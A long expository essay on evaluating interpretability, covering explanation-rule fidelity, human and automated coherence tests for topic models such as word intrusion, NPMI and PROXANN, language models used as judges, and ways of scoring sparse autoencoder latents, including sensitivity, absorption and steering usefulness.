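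Suppose a hospital uses a complex model to screen 1,000 patients for dementia, and the model labels 30 very old patients as normal because they needed several attempts to repeat an address. One set of rules explaining the model includes this odd condition and agrees with the model on 960 patients. Another omits it, mispredicts the model's label for those 30 patients, and agrees on 930. Neurologists will probably prefer the second set, and its fidelity of 93% looks respectable. But the model is most likely to be wrong about those 30 patients, and the second set gives the neurologists no way to find that out.

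Choosing groups by whether users approve of them has the same effect. If Ramon and colleagues had kept only the groups that readers found sensible, "Posts from Bob Beauchaine" would have been one of the first they removed. Users would then have approved of the explanation because it hid the fault.

Users learn nothing from a group they don't recognise, which is a good reason to build groups from categories they know. The unnamed groups for the dating site Libimseti, for example, raised fidelity without teaching readers anything. But this doesn't justify choosing groups by whether their directions match what users expect. A neurologist needs to recognise "orientation errors" to read a rule that contains the term, but she would have little reason to read rules that always matched what she already believed.

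When several explanations are about equally faithful, as is often the case, it seems reasonable to let users choose among them. In an example from Fürnkranz and colleagues, a rule can separate France's overseas departments from those on the mainland about equally well with latitude and longitude or with an odd mixture of geography and population. Choosing latitude and longitude does no harm if the rule is itself the model. But if the rule describes another model that actually relies on population, that choice is misleading even though the predictions match.

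Familiar categories can also hide a feature that pushes the prediction in a surprising direction. If somebody merged "apical lucency" with a dozen other signs of a collapsed lung, most of which support the label "atelectasis", the group could easily have a positive weight overall. A radiologist would recognise the group and agree with its direction, but would not see that apical lucency counts against the label. One precaution is to check, before merging features, whether they push the prediction the same way.

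If a feature's unexpected direction turns out to be a mistake, McInerney and colleagues suggest removing the feature from the model and testing whether the model then does better on new data. If the direction holds up, the user may learn something from it. Pazzani and colleagues say they could have tolerated the odd conditions if accuracy had required them, and that such conditions might even lead to new insights if researchers tried to explain them.

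### Teaching people new categories

Users' expectations can change, although the discussion so far has treated them as fixed. Medical students don't arrive at university expecting to see apical lucencies. They learn the category from examples and teachers. Perhaps people could learn a model's categories in the same way. If so, their failure to recognise a group would reflect their training so far rather than a permanent fault in the group.

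Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside the program, defining a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

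Four leading grandmasters then solved chess positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones. They learned by studying moves, without names or definitions for the concepts, so they seem to have acquired something like the ability that readers of explanation rules need to sort new cases.

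Four people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The study also compared the players with their own earlier scores, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions in the last stage. Grandmasters are also very different from typical users. They have spent most of their lives learning chess patterns and had a good reason to want new ones, while someone who reads an explanation of a rejected loan application once has neither advantage.

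John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim propose a more general method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people should coin new words, both for machine concepts that humans need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. Existing words, in their view, divide the world differently from the concepts inside a model, so any familiar label will fit badly. This proposal is the opposite of the usual practice of naming groups with familiar words. New words at least avoid the wrong expectations that familiar ones can create. If an analyst calls a mixed group "Cooking", for example, readers will apply the meaning they already know, whether or not it fits.

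Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. Both demonstrations taught the model a concept that people already had, so they provide no evidence that people can learn a model's concept from a new word, which an explanation would require.

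Limited evidence from another field suggests that an unfamiliar name needn't be an obstacle in itself. In a 2017 experiment that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe, Schmid and colleagues asked people questions about a family tree that they could answer from short logical definitions, such as one for "grandfather". Some saw the definitions with meaningful names and others with meaningless ones, and the meaningful names didn't consistently make people faster. But those participants were given exact definitions. A group from matrix factorisation is defined only by its list of members, so a new word for it wouldn't by itself help readers sort new items.

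Teaching people a group therefore seems most promising when it has a pattern they can learn from examples and they will use it often enough to justify the effort. A radiologist who reads a model's output every day might well learn a dozen new categories. Researchers would have to check by asking her to sort new images, because people who are used to a word can easily believe they understand it.

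## Testing whether groups of words make sense to people

Asking people to sort new items is slow, so researchers have often used quicker tests of whether a machine-made group makes sense. Several of these tests come from work on topic models, programs that find groups of words in a collection of documents without information about the documents' subjects. In the most influential kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and each document is a mixture of topics. A newspaper article about downloading films might be half "play, film, movie, theater", a third "computer, technology, system, service", and the rest "sell, sale, store, product".

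A word can have a high probability in several topics, so a topic is much like one of Ramon and colleagues' groups before they assign each page to a single group. People usually see only a topic's most probable words and have to work out from them what the topic is about.

### Spotting the intruder

*Reading Tea Leaves* introduced a test called word intrusion. For each question, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder. They chose a word with a low probability in that topic, so that it was unlikely to fit in. The word also needed a high probability in some other topic, because otherwise people might pick it out just for being rare. The researchers shuffled the six words and asked people which one was out of place.

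In {dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow}, most people quickly choose "apple", because the other five are animals. In {car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire}, they have to guess. The score for a topic is its precision:

precision = (people who chose the intruder) ÷ (people who answered)

If seven out of eight people choose "apple", precision is 0.875. Guessing would give about 0.17 on average.

A group can get a low score because of a single word that doesn't fit. One topic from the *New York Times* had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so its precision was at most 0.125. That is worse than guessing, although the other four words clearly belong together. It helps to look at which wrong answers people chose. If they are spread over many words, the group probably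 has no theme. Removing one word may be enough to fix the group if most people chose that word.

Word intrusion tests whether words belong together, which is one of the four things "semantically meaningful" can mean. It doesn't test whether the group helps anyone understand a model. Suppose a spam filter's explanation contains the group "casino, poker, jackpot, roulette, bet". If "carpet" were added, people would spot it as the intruder, but they wouldn't know whether the other words make the filter more or less likely to call an email spam, or whether they affect its predictions at all.

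Researchers also use the test on items longer than words. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a language model sorted summaries of people's conversations with chatbots into topics, and annotators looked for the one summary out of six that came from a different topic. They found it 93.3% of the time, and scored 96.7% and 97.6% in two similar tests on other texts from the same study. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was between 0.83 and 0.94. A summary gives people much more information than a single word, which may partly explain these high figures. The intruders could also come from any other topic, so many of them were probably about an obviously different subject.

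### Matching topics to documents

A second test, topic intrusion, checks whether a model has assigned the right topics to documents. Chang and colleagues showed people the title and first few sentences of a document, along with four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. According to the model, three of the topics had the largest shares in the document, and the fourth, the intruder, had a small share. People had to choose the topic that didn't belong.

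The score depends on how bad a mistake is by the model's own estimates:

topic log odds = average over people of log(share of the intruder ÷ share of the topic chosen)

Suppose the intruder's share of the document is 1%. If six of eight people choose it, each of the six contributes log(1), which is 0. The other two choose a topic with a share of 20%, and each contributes log(0.01 ÷ 0.20), or about −3. The average score is −0.75, and the best possible is 0. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) also reports a simpler score for this test, the share of people who chose the right topic.

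Wikipedia articles about one specific thing, such as the dance Lindy Hop, scored high. The article "Book" scored low because it covers history, science and commerce, and people disagreed with the model about which topics it contained.

For the Facebook data, the equivalent test would show a user's likes next to three groups that contain many of them and one that contains few or none. This could reveal a fault that word intrusion misses. In the earlier invented example, the group "Machine Learning" had 15 technical pages, but most of its likes were for football, pizza and other unrelated things. Readers would easily answer a word-intrusion question built from five of the technical pages. But if they saw a user who had liked only the football club and the pizza chain, they would probably pick "Machine Learning" as the group that didn't belong, even though the model had put it among her top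 three.

### Better predictions, worse topics

Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model: LDA, an older method called probabilistic latent semantic indexing, and the correlated topic model, which also learns which topics tend to appear together. They trained each with 50, 100 and 150 topics on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, which contained ten questions and paid 7 to 15 cents.

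At the time, researchers usually compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in documents they hadn't been trained on. The correlated topic model was generally the best of the three by that standard, but it did worst on both tests with people. LDA had the highest precision in most cases. Models that predicted better tended to have lower precision.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair to the correlated topic model. Chang and colleagues point out that its intruders could come from a topic closely related to the one in the question, which would make them harder to spot. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who chooses groups by a statistical score, as Ramon and colleagues did when they set the number of groups by fidelity. The finding doesn't carry over directly, because fidelity is different from the prediction of unseen text, but anyone who tunes groups for either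 should then test them with readers.

Chang and colleagues also removed all proper nouns before training the models, because early versions of the test required too much encyclopedic knowledge. That was reasonable for a test with casual workers, but names can be the most informative part of a group. Of the five words that identified "Posts from Bob Beauchaine", only "sank" would have remained. Most features in the Facebook data are names of some kind.

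### A score in place of readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, and *Reading Tea Leaves* ended by suggesting that someone might develop a computed score to replace them. Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, compared several such scores with people's results on intrusion and rating tasks. In a rating task, people see a topic's top words and rate how closely related they are, usually from 1 to 3. Some scores correlated well enough with people's answers that developers of topic models largely stopped running tests with people.

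The proxy score that became standard is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. For words a and b:

NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ −log P(a, b)

P(a) is the share of contexts that contain the word a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A context is typically a stretch of ten words in a large reference collection such as Wikipedia. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words, which is 45 pairs for ten words.

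Suppose each of two words appears in 1% of contexts. By chance, both would appear in 0.01% of them. If they appear together in 0.2%, which is 20 times the chance rate, their NPMI is log(20) ÷ −log(0.002), or about 0.48. The table compares this pair with three others.

| Each word appears in | Both appear in | NPMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of contexts | 0.01% (as expected by chance) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.48 |
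| 1% | 1% (always together) | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.70 |

In the second and last rows, each word appears with the other a fifth of the time. The words in the last row are 100 times rarer, and this alone raises the score from 0.48 to 0.70. NPMI therefore tends to be higher for rare words that are found together, and few readers know many of these words.

### Where the score and the readers disagree

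Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models produced, but none tested this systematically with people. Most relied on NPMI. Automated scores depend on the reference collection used to compute them, yet only ten papers stated explicitly which one they had used. The studies that had justified NPMI were about older models. Neural models often use word embeddings, which already contain much of the information about word co-occurrence that NPMI measures, so such a model could get a high NPMI without giving readers a better picture of the documents.

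The researchers then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic, because a power calculation showed that the eight used in *Reading Tea Leaves* were too few. D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI scores, and LDA was clearly second. People did better on the intrusion test with D-VAE but gave LDA higher ratings. The models also differed less in people's judgments than in NPMI. Average precision on the intrusion test was always between 0.7 and 0.8, and average ratings were between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3.

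To see how often NPMI would mislead a developer, Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as competing models. In 31% to 48% of the cases where one set scored significantly higher on NPMI, depending on the task and the texts, people's answers showed no meaningful advantage for that set. The best automated score in the study, a related measure called C_v, was wrong in about a fifth of the cases where one set scored significantly higher on it.

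The next table shows some of the topics on which NPMI and people differed most, so it exaggerates the usual disagreement.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, board of directors | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, market, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
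| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The second topic comes from death notices and the third from property advertisements. Both make sense to someone who knows the newspaper prints these, but the connection isn't obvious from the words alone. The last two topics are easy for people even though their NPMI is low, perhaps because their words seldom occur within ten words of each other.

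The two tests with people don't always agree either. Readers gave the financial abbreviations in the first row a very low rating, yet 77% of them found the intruder, perhaps because an ordinary word stands out among abbreviations even to someone who doesn't know what "otc" means. Most people considered the words in the death notices group related, but few could find the intruder. "Board of directors" may have looked like the intruder, as "taxis" did in the earlier study. So the share of people who find the intruder can overstate or understate how well people understand a group.

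### How familiarity changes the results

The clearest example of NPMI giving higher scores to rare words in the study by Hoyle and colleagues is a topic about fungi, "spore, basidia, spores, mycologist, hyphae". It scored 0.456, while a topic about music, "album, band, music, song, released", scored 0.285. Almost anybody could name the music topic and sort new words into it, but many people would have to look up words in the fungi topic.

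The workers in this study were also asked whether they knew the words they were judging. They said they did more than 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, which had the highest NPMI. Topics with higher NPMI tended to have words that fewer people knew (a correlation of −0.29). The fungus topic got an average rating of 2.6 out of 3 from people who knew its words and 2.1 from people who didn't.

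When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers of people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved substantially and NPMI matched the remaining answers better. With Wikipedia as the reference collection, NPMI's correlation with ratings rose from 0.48 to 0.59 for newspaper topics and from 0.41 to 0.51 for Wikipedia topics. But unfamiliar words explain only part of the disagreement between automated scores and people's judgments, since even the best score still showed a false winner about one time in six.

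Whether to leave these people out depends on who will use the groups. Leaving them out makes sense for a topic meant for mycologists, but in an explanation for the general public it would make the topic look clearer than it is. People also reported their own familiarity, and someone can recognise a word without knowing what it means.

### Applying a category to new documents

In *PROXANN*, Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which people say what a group is about and then use that description, neither of which the intrusion tests require. A person reads 15 top words and seven documents from one topic and writes a label for it. The person then scores seven other documents from 1 to 5 on how well each fits the label, and finally ranks those seven by how well they represent the labelled category.

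The researchers didn't simply take the seven highest-scoring documents for the first step, because these can make a topic look narrower than it is. A reader who sees only texts about banning one type of rifle may miss that the topic is gun control in general. Naming a group of Facebook pages from only its top 20 pages carries the same risk.

The study covered 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. For each collection, the researchers tested eight topics from each of three models: LDA, a neural topic model (CTM), and BERTopic, which clusters documents by their embeddings. They recruited at least four people with university degrees for every topic and kept at least three after attention checks. The table shows how much these people agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

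| Source of the groups | Wikipedia, scoring | Wikipedia, ranking | Bills, scoring | Bills, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |

The last row comes from a pilot study with six groups built from existing category labels. People agreed closely on these, which suggests that the task is clear and that low agreement on Wikipedia topics comes from the groups. There was no such check for the bills, and part of the problem there may be that the texts are hard for people without legal training.

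People can all name a group and still use it differently, as happened with one of BERTopic's groups from the bills. Its top words included "student", "school", "education" and "higher". One person called it "K-12 federal education legislation" and another called it "Educational reform and students' welfare". Agreement on how well new documents fitted the group was −0.16, slightly worse than chance. A bill about community colleges got an average of 2.5 out of 5 with a wide spread, although the model had assigned it entirely to this topic. Taken literally, the first label excludes that bill because it covers only schools, while the second is broad enough to include it. An intrusion test would probably have missed this disagreement, because "student", "school" and "education" obviously belong together.

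NPMI did not help identify the better topics. Its correlation with how well people's judgements matched the model's was between −0.18 and 0.01. The 2021 study found stronger correlations, but the older tests measured how people react to a list of words, while the new one measures how they apply a category to documents. The new test also covered only 24 topics per collection. On the bills, even one person's results barely correlated with the average of the others (0.09 for scoring and 0.18 for ranking), so no score could have predicted people's results very well there.

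Of the tests described so far, this one is closest to what a reader of explanation rules has to do. But its participants used labels they had written themselves, while a reader of rules gets someone else's. The PROXANN test builds on work by Ying and colleagues (2022), who had crowdworkers check documents against labels written by experts. A version for Facebook groups could give everyone the label "Interior Design" and ask which new pages belong. The PROXANN figures may also be a little high, because the researchers asked people to give answers most others would agree with and paid a bonus to those whose rankings came close to the average.

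### Readers who know the subject

Some of the disagreement between people and automated scores in these studies could be due to the crowdworkers' lack of specialist knowledge. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran word intrusion with five philosophy undergraduates trained in the philosophy of science. The topics came from 16,917 articles in eight journals in that field. The students answered 330 questions, each with four words from a topic and one intruder. Agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.69.

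The automated score in this study was C_v, which builds on NPMI. Top2Vec had the highest C_v of the six methods (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics), but students found the intruder in only 69% of its questions, the lowest rate. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v (0.52 to 0.62), and students found its intruders 90% of the time. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the method behind most of Ramon and colleagues' groups, ranked in the middle on both measures. Lack of training in the subject therefore can't be the whole reason people and automated scores disagree.

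Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether the intruders were easier to spot for some methods than for others. Questions were slightly harder when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, which supports Chang and colleagues' suspicion about the correlated topic model. BERTopic had probably benefited from easier intruders, but adjusting for this lowered its score by only about one percentage point and didn't change the order of the six methods.

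Five other students took a new test called word mixing. They saw eight words, either all from one topic or four from each of two similar topics, and judged whether the words came from one topic or two. This matters for explanations because a rule can use two groups at once, and a reader who can't tell them apart won't know which one a new page belongs to. Top2Vec did best on this test, so a method can produce topics that are easy to tell apart but hard to understand individually. The students often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.27. The confidence intervals were wide in both tests, and results from ten undergraduates in one field can't show which method is best for specialists in general.

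### Language models as readers

Many researchers now give these tests to language models, as others do to judge SAE latents. *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that a language model's ratings of word lists matched people's ratings better than the usual automated scores did. PROXANN describes the evidence for such ratings as mixed, because the older scores sometimes did better. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) reports both kinds of score. It uses a language model for the rating and intrusion tasks, and keeps NPMI, despite its known limits, because it is still widely used.

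The PROXANN study also gave its test to several language models. On individual documents, GPT-4o had a probability of between 0.56 and 0.71 of representing the group at least as well as a randomly chosen person. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, generally did poorly. When the models' answers were used to rank whole topics by quality, the correlation with people's ranking was almost always below 0.5, although a single person often did no better. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

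Agreement with people is still uneven for a newer model, GPT-5.5. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, studied topics whose words change over the years, such as from "desktop" and "software" to "smartphone" and "app". GPT-5.5 and three people judged how similar each topic's early and late themes were. For topics from one topic model, the correlation between GPT-5.5's judgments and the people's was between 0.50 and 0.72, depending on the collection. For topics from another, it was 0.45 on newspaper articles and slightly negative on two collections of scientific texts. Each correlation is based on only 20 topics and is therefore imprecise, but a researcher who had checked GPT-5.5 only on the first topic model's topics would have trusted it too much on the second model's topics.

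A language model also differs from a panel of readers. PROXANN notes that its language model stands in for a single person, whereas a strong sign of a bad group is that several people disagree about it, as they did about the education bills. PROXANN also suggests that the model may have given some Wikipedia topics overly specific labels because it knew more about the subjects than the participants did. A model that knows what basidia are might rate the fungus topic much as a mycologist would, which would make its rating a poor guide to how most people see the topic.

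## Testing features learned inside neural networks

Each group that researchers find inside a neural network is only a number that a computer can calculate for any input. It has no list of members, whereas a topic comes with a list of words and a metafeature with a list of pages.

### How a latent becomes a category

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, go through the procedure for a language model that sorts news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The model splits an article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at a given layer it represents each token in its context by 768 numbers. Single numbers of this kind are hard to interpret, because one of them often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to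 rebuild the 768 numbers from a stock of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + … + f6144 × d6144

The 768 numbers of one token are written as x. Each d is a direction, a pattern of 768 numbers that stays the same for all tokens. Each f is an activation, the amount of that pattern in this token. The SAE has 6,144 directions, but at most eight activations can be above zero for any one token. Training adjusts the directions to bring the sum as close to x as possible. An SAE latent is one of these directions together with its activation.

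Ramon and colleagues' factorisation made data easier to read by using few groups. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has more latents than there were numbers in the original activations, so a person can hope to read the result only because few latents are active at once.

Training takes no account of what a latent means, so researchers have to infer it. They run many articles through both networks, find the tokens that activate the latent most, read them in context, and guess what they have in common. One latent in the news model was most active on sports statistics. Someone who labels it "sports statistics" will expect it to be active on other sports statistics too, so the label is a category that people can get wrong.

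Five doctoral students who research interpretability or explainability tried a tool for exploring these latents. Some found latents they couldn't interpret, or whose behaviour they had trouble reproducing with their own texts. One reason is that the tool showed only a short excerpt around each token. Words outside the excerpt also affect the activation, so a user who copies the excerpt into the tool's test box may get a different result.

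### Scoring descriptions automatically

Some SAEs have a million latents, so researchers usually have language models guess what each latent represents and check the guesses. Bills and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 for single neurons, and it now provides the standard proxy score for SAE latents. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used for latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

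One language model gets 15 short texts in which the latent is active, with the activating words marked, and must describe what the latent responds to in one sentence of at most 30 words. In the printed example, most of the marked words are "round" or "circular", in texts about things like mosquito bites and craters on the Moon, and the description is about words for round shapes. A second language model, the judge, gets this description and 15 new texts, and lists those in which it predicts the latent is active. The score is the share of new texts that the judge classifies correctly.

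Six of the 15 new texts in the example contain "round" or "circular". Five of these are about shapes, and the other is about the eleventh round of a sports series. If the latent is active only on the five about shapes and the judge lists all six, the judge is right about 14 of the 15 texts and scores 0.93. But a judge that listed nothing would be right about ten texts and score 0.67 without using the description, so a score means little unless it is compared with what an empty answer would get.

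Jin, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge and checked it against three annotators from a university. The annotators did both steps for 30 latents, writing their own descriptions and then making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3% of their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's. The researchers also used the human predictions to score each latent. These scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the automated scores, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators.

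I find the correlation more informative than the 97.3% agreement. Many of the test texts have nothing to do with the latent, and these easy cases raise the agreement. It is easy to see, for example, that a text about a customer who changes his mind isn't about round shapes. The correlation depends on whether people and the judge have trouble with the same latents, which matters to anyone who uses the score to tell good latents from bad ones. But thirty latents are too few to estimate it precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87. The annotators also applied their own descriptions, so the check doesn't show how well a person can apply one that a language model wrote.

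### Small tests with people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a simpler test with sixteen people who were not experts in the field. A vision transformer is an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats tokens. Participants saw the pictures and patches that most activated a feature, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether they could interpret it. Some features were SAE latents and others were the network's own neurons, but participants didn't know which were which. They rated latents as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, and so did the researchers when they rated features blind.

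This design is good for comparing two kinds of feature, because a general tendency to answer "yes" affects both equally, but it can't establish that the people who answered "yes" understood the feature. For example, one latent in the study responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches. Anybody who saw its top pictures could reasonably answer "yes, corners", and would then wrongly expect it to respond to a corner that lies across several patches.

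Latents in the middle layers got lower ratings. Some respond to things like the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point in a perspective view. The researchers found that some latents are hard to put into words even when the pictures that activate them most show a clear pattern.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gave participants a harder task. Participants saw five photographs of birds, each divided into 16 squares. Every square had a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how active a latent was there. Participants wrote down what they thought the latent responded to, then filled in the scores for ten new photographs. The study measured the correlation between their scores and the real ones, which would be about 0 if they guessed. It covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water, because even these took people 25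 minutes on average.

People averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The language model Gemma, which worked from written captions of the squares instead of the photographs, scored 0.66 and 0.88. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma's scores with the participants' for each of 14 photographs and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They conclude that their automated score captures what people perceive, but they acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise, and the interval includes very weak correlations.

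The researchers kept 16 of the study's 21 participants, removing those whose descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". This is reasonable for people who weren't trying, but it would also remove people who tried and couldn't see what the latents respond to, so the averages may be too high to represent ordinary readers.

The study also tested only two latents, those for branches and water, and left more than 12,000 others in the same SAE untested. Adding participants would only have made the results for those two more precise. Both were among the most strongly activating latents, and both have everyday names.

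None of these studies reports a test with experts in the subject of the data. The doctoral students knew a lot about SAEs, which is different from knowing about the news. An ornithologist might recognise a marking of one bird family in a latent that other people would call "part of a wing", and might also notice if the latent is active on the wrong families.

With so little evidence from people, conclusions depend heavily on which proxy score researchers choose. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their prediction score with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. In the last layer of one image model, SAE latents did better than the network's raw features on the prediction score (0.35 against 0.28) but worse on monosemanticity (0.050 against 0.060). A researcher could therefore report that the SAE made the network easier or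 harder to read, depending on the score.

### Latents that leave out part of their category

Suppose a latent is active on 40 out of 100 harmful requests and on nothing else. An analyst who reads its top examples will call it "harmful requests". The automated score then uses, say, five texts that activate the latent and ten random texts that happen to include no harmful requests. The judge gets all 15 right and the latent scores 1.00, although someone who relied on it to catch harmful requests would miss 60 of the 100.

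Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to its activating examples. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. They left descriptions of the latent out of the prompt because, in early trials, including them made the new texts less likely to activate it. They attributed this to the descriptions being too general.

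Of 1,347 latents with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these were at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call this many, though it is a small share. The true share may well be different, because they had to exclude nearly four fifths of their original sample. Some of the excluded latents were too rare to test, and others were often inactive even on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs.

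When a text written by GPT-4.1-mini failed to activate a latent, the cause was usually the latent rather than a poor match between the text and the latent's examples. Annotators compared 102 texts with a latent's examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

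One known cause of such gaps is absorption. An SAE may have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but only a few latents can be active on each token, so training favors using one latent instead of two. The latent for "short" comes to encode the first letter as well, and the general latent stays inactive on that word. An accurate name for the general latent would be "starts with S, except for *short*", with further exceptions for other words. Readers who see only the top examples cannot discover these exceptions.

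Jin, Wang and colleagues developed C2R, a training method that reduces absorption, and compared it with other methods. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training method | Automated score | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.931 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.930 | 0.082 |
| C2R | 0.931 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.931 | 0.036 |

Absorption is about five times as high in the first row as in the last, but the automated score is nearly the same in all four. Jin, Wang and colleagues present the steady score as a good result because it means their method doesn't harm interpretability. It also means the score doesn't help find latents affected by absorption.

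### Different texts, different descriptions

A latent's top examples depend on which texts are searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron appeared to share one simple concept, but when the researchers took sentences from a different collection of texts, the same neuron could appear to stand for something else. Directions that combined several neurons had the same problem. This happens partly because any one collection contains only a narrow range of the sentences people could write, so the researchers advised testing an interpretation on several collections.

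Their experiments predate the common use of SAEs on language models, and researchers adopted SAEs partly because neurons mix concepts. The result therefore doesn't show how often latents mislead people in this way. But people still name latents by reading top examples, and the automated score can't reveal the illusion if the test texts come from the same collection as those examples. The latent for water in Chiaburu and colleagues' study came from photographs of birds. Checking what activates it in photographs of kitchens and streets would help show whether it is a latent for water in general.

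### Readable latents aren't always useful ones

Researchers often use latents to steer a model's writing towards a concept such as cake. They do this by adding a latent's direction to the model's internal numbers while it generates text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used 90 SAEs from three language models to test whether the latents that people can understand are also the ones that work for steering.

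The automated score measured readability. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction, and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. This prevents a latent from scoring well by making the model repeat "cake" endlessly.

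SAEs with more readable latents tended to be somewhat better for steering (rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.298). Ignoring ties, the more readable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, at 0.54, and was not significant in those with several hundred.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about its next word. This improved steering by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and readability fell to about zero. Among latents with a strong effect on the output, a high automated score did not predict which SAE would steer better.

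These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't directly show whether a readable latent steers better than an unreadable one in the same SAE. Language models also supplied both scores. Steering is only one use of latents. A developer could use the news model's latents to find out which articles the model gets wrong, and for that she needs to be able to read the latents, even if they can't change what a model writes.

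### Using labels that people have already written

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) proposes using labels from existing data sets instead of tests with people. One data set, CUB, contains bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. If a latent is active on exactly the photographs that annotators marked as showing a striped breast, the researchers count it as matching a human concept.

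They measure the match with a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × (photographs with both) ÷ (photographs where the latent is active + photographs with the attribute)

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and a latent is active on 60 photographs, 50 of them striped. Its F1 is 100 ÷ 160, or about 0.63. An SAE may also split a concept between latents, perhaps with one for striped sparrows and another for striped thrushes. The method therefore combines up to three latents and treats the attribute as present if any of them is active. If a second latent is active on 40 other photographs, 35 of them striped, the pair's F1 is 170 ÷ 200, or 0.85. Combining latents this way helps when each covers different cases of a concept, but not when one stands for stripes and another for breasts, because the pair would then also be active on striped wings and plain breasts.

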